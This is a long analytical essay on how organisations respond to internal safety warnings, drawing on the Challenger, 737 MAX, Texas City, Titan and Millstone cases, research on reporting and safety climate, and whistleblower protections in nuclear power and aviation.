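In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seals had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They did the same when later flights came back with more damage, until damage that would once have alarmed them looked routine. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Some of the engineers who objected the night before the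 launch had taken part in it.

By her account, the managers asked the engineers for the kind of evidence that NASA always demanded. The engineers wanted to reject a risk that everyone had formally accepted, and their data did not clearly support their case, because gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

A courteous manager applying the same rules to the same charts might well have launched too. If Vaughan is right, the amount of damage leaders have come to accept reveals more about the danger than the way they speak to critics. But her account does not entirely excuse the managers. Boisjoly testified that reviews normally required engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Any organisation that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop will overrule warnings that are correct but uncertain.

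Thiokol also reassigned Allan McDonald, the manager who had refused to sign the launch approval and then told the commission about the teleconference. He regained his standing only after members of Congress objected, and later led the redesign of the joint. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because insulating foam had struck it during launch. NASA had grown used to such strikes, so investigators drew on Vaughan's idea.

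### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

A September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the danger had come up early. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Nobody seems to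 have mocked or threatened the people who raised these concerns, but the concerns did not change the assumption behind the design.

The committee also looked at Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who approve parts of a design on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of them knew about the simulator result, and the staff found no evidence that they had told the FAA. The staff obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These results are concerning because the representatives' job was to act for the regulator. But the figures do not show that anyone suppressed a warning about MCAS, and Boeing had at least asked its representatives about pressure.

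Ed Pierson, the best-known critic at Boeing, raised a separate concern about production. He was a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, and in June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and production problems were endangering quality. He recommended halting the line, but Boeing kept it running. Pierson later told Congress that when he said the military would stop for less, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

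Boeing called any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes completely unfounded. The main failure was in the design of MCAS, not in the factory. Ethiopian investigators later attributed the faulty sensor on the second flight to a production defect, but American investigators thought a bird had probably struck it. Pierson's case is therefore weaker evidence about the crashes than it first appears. Even if the Americans were right, Boeing may have been wrong to ignore him, since his concerns could have been well founded without explaining the crashes.

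Boeing and the FAA both said that the 737 MAX had complied with the certification rules. The committee's staff accepted this and concluded that the rules must be inadequate, which is close to Vaughan's view of NASA. The staff all worked for one political party, but much of their evidence came from Boeing's own records.

In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA on Congress's instructions reported on safety culture at Boeing, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing thousands of pages of documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees, and some staff doubted that the company's internal reporting system would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect the representatives' pay and furlough ranking. Fear of retaliation therefore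 persisted for years after the crashes, even though the company had strong reasons to remove it, including a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the directors of failing to oversee safety.

### BP's Texas City refinery

At BP's Texas City refinery, the warnings came from managers as well as workers. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which spilled from a vent and exploded near trailers full of contractors. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

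Before the explosion, the BP refinery's manager, Don Parus, had warned his superiors that the site was dangerous. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, counted 23 deaths there in the previous 30 years. Consultants whom Parus hired to survey the workforce reported in early 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of catastrophe. The site's safety plan for that year listed the risk that someone would be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, BP's senior executives were asking their refineries to cut budgets by a quarter.

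The executives also had injury figures that looked excellent. In 2004 the site's recorded injury rate was the lowest in its history and about a third of the refinery average. After the explosion, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. In 2007 the panel concluded that BP had mistaken its falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

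The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing frequent accidents that usually hurt one person, such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The two need different work, so a refinery can keep lowering its injury rate without reducing the risk of a process accident such as an overflowing tower.

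A leader with such figures can sincerely believe that the critics are exaggerating. The panel saw no sign that anyone at BP, from the board down, had acted in bad faith, and its members doubted that BP was the only company with these problems. BP paid for the panel's review, but the Chemical Safety Board, which BP did not pay, also criticised the company's reliance on injury rates. BP's own managers were commissioning the criticism, so an outsider who judged the company by how respectfully it treated critics might have been impressed, even though its executives failed to give the refinery what it needed.

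### The warnings nobody investigates

In all four cases, people inside the organisation knew about a serious problem, and the organisation carried on. Accident inquiries can't show that overruling a warning usually leads to disaster, because governments hold them only after something has gone wrong.

The rocket company from the previous section shows how misleading this pattern can be. If its leader ignores every warning over 10,000 launches, there are 100 catastrophes, and investigators would find that the leader had ignored a warning before 60 of them. That sounds damning, but the investigators would never look at the 990 ignored warnings that were not followed by a catastrophe. Someone who read only the inquiries would think that every ignored warning ended in catastrophe.

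The engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch ran into the same problem. The Rogers Commission pointed out that a plot of only the flights with damaged O-rings showed no clear relationship between temperature and damage. Adding the undamaged flights made the relationship obvious, which supported the case against launching. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below.

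Hindsight adds a second distortion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, and mostly did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. Experts are susceptible to a related bias. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

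Readers who know how the Titan ended will look first for Lochridge's remarks about the hull, but the hull is the tenth of 34 entries in his table, between the support beams and the ballast bag. Other entries concern missing bolts and parts held on with zip ties, and Lochridge adds in a note after the table that a sample of the floor gave off toxic fumes when burned. A director reading the report in January 2018 would not have known which problem mattered most, but he would have seen that Lochridge wanted the hull tested before anyone went down in the Titan.

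Lochridge and Boisjoly both put their warnings in writing before the accidents, so hindsight can't have distorted their accounts. What witnesses recall after a disaster is weaker evidence, especially if they have been fired or face a lawsuit.

Comparing warnings overruled before accidents with warnings that no accident followed would require better records. A company could log every safety objection when it arrives, its response and what happened afterwards, and keep the log whether or not there was an accident. Investigators could then mix the file from a disaster with files from projects that ended safely, remove the outcomes, and ask engineers which projects they would have stopped. Reports of near misses, which aviation collects systematically, would also help, since near misses are far more common than disasters and include dangers that someone caught in time.

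Such records would also have gaps. A company where people trust their managers may report more near misses than a dangerous company where they don't, so a low count can be a bad sign. Records of small accidents can mislead, as BP's did. Data on submersibles are limited because, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada noted, operators do not always report incidents to the authorities.

Someone also has to act on the records. The bang in July 2022 was OceanGate's own near miss, and its instruments recorded abnormal strain afterwards. The company analysed its strain data inconsistently, had no set plan for responding to anomalies, and left the hull in service.

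## Studies of speaking up, safety climate and whistleblowing

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who use statistics can study many hospital wards, factories or companies that will never have a disaster. But they can usually count only what people reported, and people report less when they are afraid.

### Why better-led wards had more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, joined a Harvard team investigating drug errors in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight units. Detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly, although Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to be making more than ten times as many errors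 as the worst.

Edmondson then had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without revealing her results or her interpretation. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that mistakes were natural and that they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes the other extreme, where managers tended to wear business suits and one nurse who had made a mistake "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends at least on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. She thought that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

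Two wards with invented figures show how this can mislead someone:

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fear the manager | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Staff trust the manager | 60 | 50% | 30 |

The second ward makes 40% fewer errors than the first but reports three times as many. A hospital director who sees only the number of reports will promote the wrong manager. In this reporting paradox, more reported problems can mean a healthier organisation.

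A high count can still be a bad sign, though. If staff on both wards reported half their errors, the counts would be 50 and 30, and the director would be right to worry about the first ward. Counts are misleading when organisations differ more in how openly staff report errors than in how carefully they work.

Edmondson's study had only eight units and no perfect count of the errors staff made, so some of the well-liked units may also have been careless. But other research suggests that staff report so few errors that differences in reporting could produce the paradox. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. If nurses on another ward made the same number of errors but reported one in 100, that ward would look ten times as dangerous.

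Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Firms with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary in U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline* adds that companies with robust reporting systems were more profitable and that fewer of their employees took complaints to regulators.

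The two researchers take this as a sign that managers were getting ahead of problems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) says that more reports need not mean more problems. Their reading is plausible, but a profitable, well-run firm might be able to afford both a good hotline and good lawyers. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so has an interest in the result. Most importantly, the reports covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. A firm could respond well to such reports and still dismiss an engineer's unwelcome theory about a reactor.

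Some executives misread the number of hotline reports. In a 2018 article on the NAVEX Global site, the researchers wrote that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. They pointed out that a company can easily meet that goal by not telling employees about the hotline or not making them comfortable using it.

#### Fear differs from team to team

Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for what the open wards had. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines it as members' shared belief that their team is safe for "interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. It differs from being close-knit, because members of a close-knit team may keep quiet to avoid spoiling the mood.

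In a study of 51 teams at one manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more learning, and teams that learned more performed better. A team's confidence in its own abilities did not predict learning after controlling for psychological safety. Because the study covered only one company, it cannot show whether the result holds elsewhere. It also measured how well teams performed rather than how safely they worked.

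Both studies make it harder to judge a firm by its chief executive. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she saw were "very much a local phenomenon", found in groups of four to 20 people and not across the whole hospital. So a chief executive who dismisses safety critics may still employ a few supervisors whose engineers tell them everything, though those concerns may not reach anyone else.

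### Does a good safety climate prevent injuries?

The largest body of research concerns safety climate, employees' beliefs about how much their firm values safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combines 90 studies, excluding driving accidents. After correction for unreliable measurements, the correlation between safety climate and safe behaviour was 0.49 for individuals' perceptions and 0.51 for perceptions shared by a group. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

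The link looked stronger for voluntary behaviour than for behaviour the rules required. For a group's shared climate, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.40, though the margins of error overlapped. The researchers counted speaking up and whistleblowing as voluntary safety behaviour. Of all the factors they examined, group climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries, while knowing how to work safely had no statistically significant association.

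Many of these studies asked the same workers about both the safety climate and their own conduct, often at one time. Contented workers may rate both highly, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

Another problem is reverse causation, because injuries can worsen the safety climate. Someone who sees a colleague crushed by a forklift will probably think less of the company's attitude to safety afterwards. If researchers survey that person and then look up the past year's injuries, they will find a poor climate alongside a high injury rate, and may wrongly conclude that the climate caused the injuries.

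*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether they measured injuries or safety climate first. Past injuries predicted a group's climate (a correlation of −0.29) better than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). But the researchers call the difference very small, and the combined samples were only 251 and 448. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found that climate was the better predictor (−0.33, against −0.22 for past injuries), though it combined individual-level and group-level results.

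Converting the correlations into probabilities shows how small the difference is. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve (injuries don't quite), a group with a below-average climate would have about a 58% chance of an above-average injury rate later. A group with above-average injuries would have about a 59% chance of a below-average climate later. Both effects are probably real, but neither is strong enough to identify a dangerous workplace with much confidence.

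Perceived management commitment to safety, the part of safety climate that reflects whether workers think their managers care about safety, predicted later injuries better than injuries predicted it (correlations of −0.30 and −0.22). It was also the only part of the climate whose link to later injuries held up consistently across settings. Of the measures in this research, it comes closest to whether leaders listen. Even so, low perceived commitment would raise the chance of above-average injuries only to about 60%.

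The other complications pull in different directions:

- Climate lost some of its power to predict injuries when researchers tracked injuries for longer, so an old survey is weak evidence about a firm today.
- Many questionnaires ask how risky the job is. Roofers will say that it is very risky and will also get hurt more often, whatever their managers are like, and this inflates the correlation.
- Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, out of fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If this happens most in firms with a bad climate, those firms look safer than they are, and the correlation comes out too weak.

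The last of these is the reporting paradox again. Nobody knows how far it cancels out the bias in the other direction.

### Chief executives and injury records

Researchers have rarely been able to measure how chief executives treat critics, so they use traits that can be measured from public data. The closest is overconfidence, which finance researchers often infer from how executives handle their own stock options, such as holding them long after a cautious person would have cashed them in.

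Findings on overconfident leaders conflict. RAND's *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health*, a research review, associates overconfidence and a focus on short-term results with more workplace injuries. But *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, a working paper, reports that firms with overconfident chief executives have significantly fewer industrial accidents. It attributes this to their heavy spending on equipment and research, some of which happens to make work safer. The effect was strongest in firms short of cash, where a more cautious leader would have cut back, and it shrank when regulations restrained the spending.

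Both could be right, since an overconfident leader might buy better machines and also ignore the people who operate them. On the working paper's explanation, a leader can make a workplace safer without meaning to and without listening to anybody. That is less reassuring about new hazards, because new machinery replaces older machinery whose dangers people already understand, while an overconfident leader who invests heavily in an untried technology may be creating the danger.

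Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* describes research from Finland, using US injury records, in which companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had fewer injuries and illnesses. Perhaps a powerful leader can push safety measures through. But employees may report fewer injuries if they are more afraid of a boss whom nobody can overrule, and the records would look the same in either case.

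Newer work examines whether chief executives' childhood experience of natural disasters is related to their companies' safety. Researchers writing in HR Law Canada say they traced where more than 500 heads of large US corporations lived between the ages of five and 15, and compared the companies' safety between 2002 and 2011. Companies whose leaders had lived through a natural disaster at that age had almost 24% fewer work-related injuries (Education News Canada, 2026). The difference held after the researchers allowed for firm size, industry, financial pressure and union strength. This fits Bostrom's suspicion that people take disasters they have witnessed more seriously. But boards choose chief executives, and a board that prefers cautious people may also run a cautious company.

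Chief executives seem to affect front-line injuries indirectly. ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* covers a study that tested the common view that the effect is direct, and found that it came only through the company's safety climate. Tucker and Germain, in *New Research*, report that the firms had 15 to 3,085 employees. Some were therefore about as small as a start-up, but in a firm of 50,000 the influence would presumably be weaker and less direct.

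Executives are poor judges of their own companies' safety. ISHN's *Defensive about safety* describes a telephone survey of 404 senior executives, of whom 65.9% thought their company was safer than others in its industry and 5.8% thought it was less safe. Many said they had relied on injury and insurance figures. BP took reassurance from figures of this kind before the Texas City explosion.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

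Fraud is a useful comparison because somebody inside the company usually knows about it and the leaders often want it hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Whistleblowers exposed 17% of the 216 cases, according to *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010), published by the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News.

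A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues gives a fuller breakdown, with slightly different figures. Employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, and auditors and the media 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, exposed 6%. People whose job was to find fraud found only 35% of it before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

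A company that frightened every employee into silence would therefore shut off one of the most productive sources, but four out of five frauds came out some other way. This counts against the idea that everything depends on whether leaders listen. However, journalists and analysts can look for fraud in the accounts that listed companies must publish, while companies don't have to publish strain readings from their hulls. Nobody knows how many frauds never surfaced, and these shares cover only those that did.

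Employees also had little to gain from reporting fraud. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was fraud against the government, where the US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, used this law to test whether money changes behaviour. Appeals-court decisions had increased the financial incentive to sue. Because judges made that change, rather than companies or their employees, it is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of firms. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share were settled.

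If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, the share of suits that the government thought worth joining should have fallen, but it rose. In terms of the rocket example, the incentive produced more warnings without raising the share of false alarms. A related study by Lee, as described by the University of Chicago's business school, found that exposure to whistleblowing under state versions of the False Claims Act cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's own reward programme had an effect of about the same size. Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the evidence on reward programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call it "rather encouraging".

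#### How often retaliation follows

In a 2019 draft on False Claims Act cases, Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers had reported internally before contacting regulators in only half the cases. They were less likely to do so at firms with weaker governance, and those firms were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Employees who went straight to the government may therefore have judged their employers correctly. Companies often complain that critics should have raised the matter internally first, which is sometimes fair, depending on how the company would have responded.

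Another of their papers, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who filed such suits. They lost income, but could expect about $140,000 for coming forward, which helped offset the loss. In the 2019 draft, the career damage was less severe than earlier research had found.

None of this evidence shows how likely an ordinary employee is to suffer for raising a concern. Lawsuits probably overstate how often things go wrong, because people whose managers fixed the problem and thanked them have no reason to sue. Lawsuits may also miss people who suffered but couldn't afford a lawyer, or who signed a settlement and kept quiet. A survey could reach both groups, but it would rely on employees' own views of why they missed a promotion, which can be mistaken. People who raise safety concerns may not be able to expect $140,000, since reward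 programmes mostly concern money owed to governments or investors.

### From injuries and fraud to catastrophes

None of these researchers measured catastrophes. The injuries in the climate studies are mainly everyday ones, and BP's experience shows that preventing those takes different work from preventing explosions. Beus (2019) notes that commentators have attributed both the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to poor safety climates, but the commentators made that judgment in hindsight.

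Apart from the work on court decisions and rewards, most of the studies are correlational, so they can't show that changing how leaders treat people would change the outcome. The effect sizes are even less likely to carry over to other industries, so a correlation of −0.30 between management commitment and injuries implies nothing definite about an AI company or a pathogen laboratory.

The mechanism is more likely to apply across settings. A nurse who has given the wrong dose and a technician who has seen an odd pressure reading face much the same choice about whether to report it, and both will think about what happened to the last person who spoke up. This gives some support to the claim that punishing critics leads to silence, provided that someone has noticed the danger. At least one person always knows about a fraud, but perhaps nobody notices the danger in the kind of accident that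 worried Perrow.

Fraud is also easier to prove than the risk of a future accident. A whistleblower can show a court false invoices, but an engineer who thinks a hull will fail on some future dive is making a forecast. Good forecasts are often hard to tell from bad ones until it is too late, so a reward that works well for reports of fraud might attract a much larger share of false alarms if offered for warnings of disaster.

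The reporting paradox, however, is a matter of arithmetic and applies wherever people can choose whether to report. Suppose a regulator oversees two companies that run the same hazardous process, and this year one has disclosed 40 incidents and the other two. She can't tell from those figures which is safer. She could send inspectors to check the maintenance logs and instrument records at both sites, which would at least catch the incidents that left a trace. If they found 50 incidents at the first company and 60 at the second, the companies would be about equally accident-prone. But the first would have disclosed 80% of its incidents and the second about 3%, so the regulator would have a good reason to visit the second more often.

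## How nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil handle dissent

Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil all have arrangements that do not rely on the goodwill of a company's leaders, such as regulators checking maintenance logs. These arrangements are supposed to get a warning to someone who can act on it, whatever the leaders think of the person who gave it.

### How nuclear plants watch each other

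Since 1978, US law has protected nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. The provision, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, bars employers from firing or penalising them for it, and the Department of Labor can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can fine a company that retaliates or revoke its licence. In 1996 the NRC added that it expected every plant to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to take concerns to their managers or the NRC, and managers deal with them promptly. This was a policy statement, so the NRC cannot fine a plant merely for falling short of it.

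The industry also reviews itself. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years it sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant to watch how people work. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Executives who ignore campaigners may still care what their peers think.

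Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, covers damage to their plants and also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own liability insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. Because the other operators would pay part of the bill for a firm that could not cover the damage itself, they have a reason to identify careless operators before an accident happens.

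The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, and it keeps its reports confidential. The confidentiality makes people more candid with its teams but prevents the public from checking their work. INPO's influence is greatest when a regulator is also involved. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO then pressed the owner's board for deeper changes than its managers had proposed, and the chief executive left.

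### Millstone

These arrangements did not stop managers from punishing critics at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut, owned by Northeast Utilities. According to Time's 1996 investigation *Nuclear Warriors*, about two dozen employees claimed that the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. The NRC fined the company in two of these cases, including that of Paul Blanch, whom a trade journal had recently named engineer of the year. Blanch faced harassment across the company after he found that some of Unit 3's safety instruments did not work properly. According to an internal company document from 1996, 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

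George Galatis, a senior engineer, worried about the pool where Unit 1 stored its used fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* reported his allegation that for 20 years the company had moved all 580 fuel assemblies into the pool during refuelling, although it was allowed to move only a third of them. At his request the company brought in a consultant, who agreed that nobody had properly analysed the danger. In August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC.

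The NRC had not treated critics well either. Time reported that its inspectors had known about the fuel practice since at least 1987 and done nothing. An NRC investigator discussed Galatis's charges with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called inadvertent. A colleague who had testified in support of Galatis said that within a week a human-resources officer called him in, told him he wasn't a team player and went through the company's termination policies. The officer called his account slanted. A Connecticut state council criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond properly to employees' concerns.

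Millstone Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995. The NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) reports that investigators then found that Unit 1's refuelling practices did not match its safety documents, and that the company shut the other two reactors in early 1996 because of problems with safety equipment. That June, the NRC barred all three from restarting without a vote by its commissioners.

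#### The 1996 order

In October 1996, the NRC responded to the retaliation with its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*. The order cites the company's own reviews, which had found since 1991 that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, a problem the company had not fixed.

The NRC had also been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, and took this as a sign that the company's own system for handling concerns did not work. A high number of reports on Edmondson's hospital wards meant that nurses trusted their manager, but Millstone's employees were reporting to an outsider, so a high number suggested that they did not trust theirs.

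Under the order, the company had to do several things before it could restart any reactor:

- It had to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and start carrying it out.
- It had to hire an independent overseer approved by the NRC, whose staff had never been directly involved in the work they would be checking.
- The overseer could go anywhere on the site, survey employees and investigate harassment. It had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months.
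- An employee who would not go to the company or the NRC could tell the overseer, which had to pass the allegation to the NRC and limit who else learned the employee's name.

The overseer would stay after the restart until the NRC was satisfied. Northeast Utilities chose and paid the overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, which might have tempted the consultants to write favorable reports in the hope of more business. To prevent this, their contract barred them from working for the company for a year after the order ended.

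The company increased the staff handling employee concerns from three or four people to about 25. Even so, in the summer of 1997, it punished two contract workers in its valve programme. This time, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1999), investigations by the company and its overseer identified the problem, and the company reversed the punishments and reported the problem to the NRC. Managers also set up a board to review proposed dismissals and other serious discipline before they took effect. The NRC (1999) later proposed an $88,000 fine.

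In December 1997 the NRC (1997) proposed fines of $2.1 million for the plant's other violations, the largest it had ever proposed. Unit 3 could generate about 1,150 megawatts. At an assumed price of $30 a megawatt-hour, it would earn about $830,000 a day, so the fines equaled less than three days of one reactor's output. The shutdown lasted more than two years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the lost revenue and repair costs nearly bankrupted the owner.

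The commissioners allowed Unit 3 to restart in June 1998. The following January, the staff recommended ending the order, while admitting that there was still "some fragility" in the new programmes (NRC, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, 1999). Four commissioners agreed (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 1999). The chairman, Shirley Jackson, objected because the company had promised to continue outside audits only voluntarily, and she wanted that promise to be binding before the order was lifted.

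#### What changed at Millstone

Millstone seems to have improved a lot. Surveys and interviews in 1998 found that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns. The number of allegations reaching the NRC fell, and in 2020, under a different owner, it was three, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). This was no more than the industry average. A low count could also mean that employees had become afraid to speak, but the 1998 surveys make that unlikely for the period just after the restart.

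The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because the order, the loss of revenue and the publicity came at about the same time, and the company also replaced key managers. Millstone therefore does not show that outside pressure can make a plant safe while the same people run it. The plant had been subject to a legal ban on retaliation and occasional fines for years, and had an internal complaints office, but these were not enough. Technical problems, rather than retaliation, originally shut the reactors, and the NRC then refused to let them restart until the company dealt with its treatment of employees.

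In September 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $10 million, partly for making false statements to the NRC about the qualifications of people applying to become reactor operators.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy, operated under the same laws, regulator and peer reviewers as Millstone. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped. The surrounding steel should have held it in place, but acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the hole by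 chance.

The NRC had missed several signs of the damage. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and knew that the deposits were clogging air monitors, but did not realise what this meant. While the steel was probably corroding, the NRC rated the owner a "good performer" and so inspected the plant less.

The NRC also came close to shutting the plant. After another reactor developed cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why waiting was safe. FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC had no written guidance on when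 to close a plant, and disagreed when GAO recommended writing some.

The company had also misled the NRC. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running. A jury later convicted two employees, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The NRC concluded that weaknesses in the plant's safety culture were among the root causes of the corrosion.

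A regulator's power to close a plant is of little use if nobody tells it why it should. Galatis gave the NRC specific allegations about Millstone and kept pressing them. At Davis-Besse, the NRC seems to have relied mainly on information from the company, which wanted to keep operating.

Once the damage was obvious, the NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for about two years and required yearly outside assessments for five more. In 2010, an inspection the NRC had required found new cracks before they could cause similar damage. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the agency's senior managers accepted 49 of 51 recommendations for changing how it worked.

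### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

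The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took it over as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may ring to ask questions, then remove the part of the form that identifies the sender and post it back as proof of the report. The FAA can't use the report against the sender, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

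NASA analysts can send out alerts, but they can't ground an aircraft or make an airline change anything. Because the reports are voluntary, their number is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs.

Removing names from reports works best for mistakes that many people could have made. A pilot who misreads a chart is one of thousands, so removing her name hides her identity. An engineer who doubts a design may be one of only four people who know about the problem, so her managers could guess who wrote the report.

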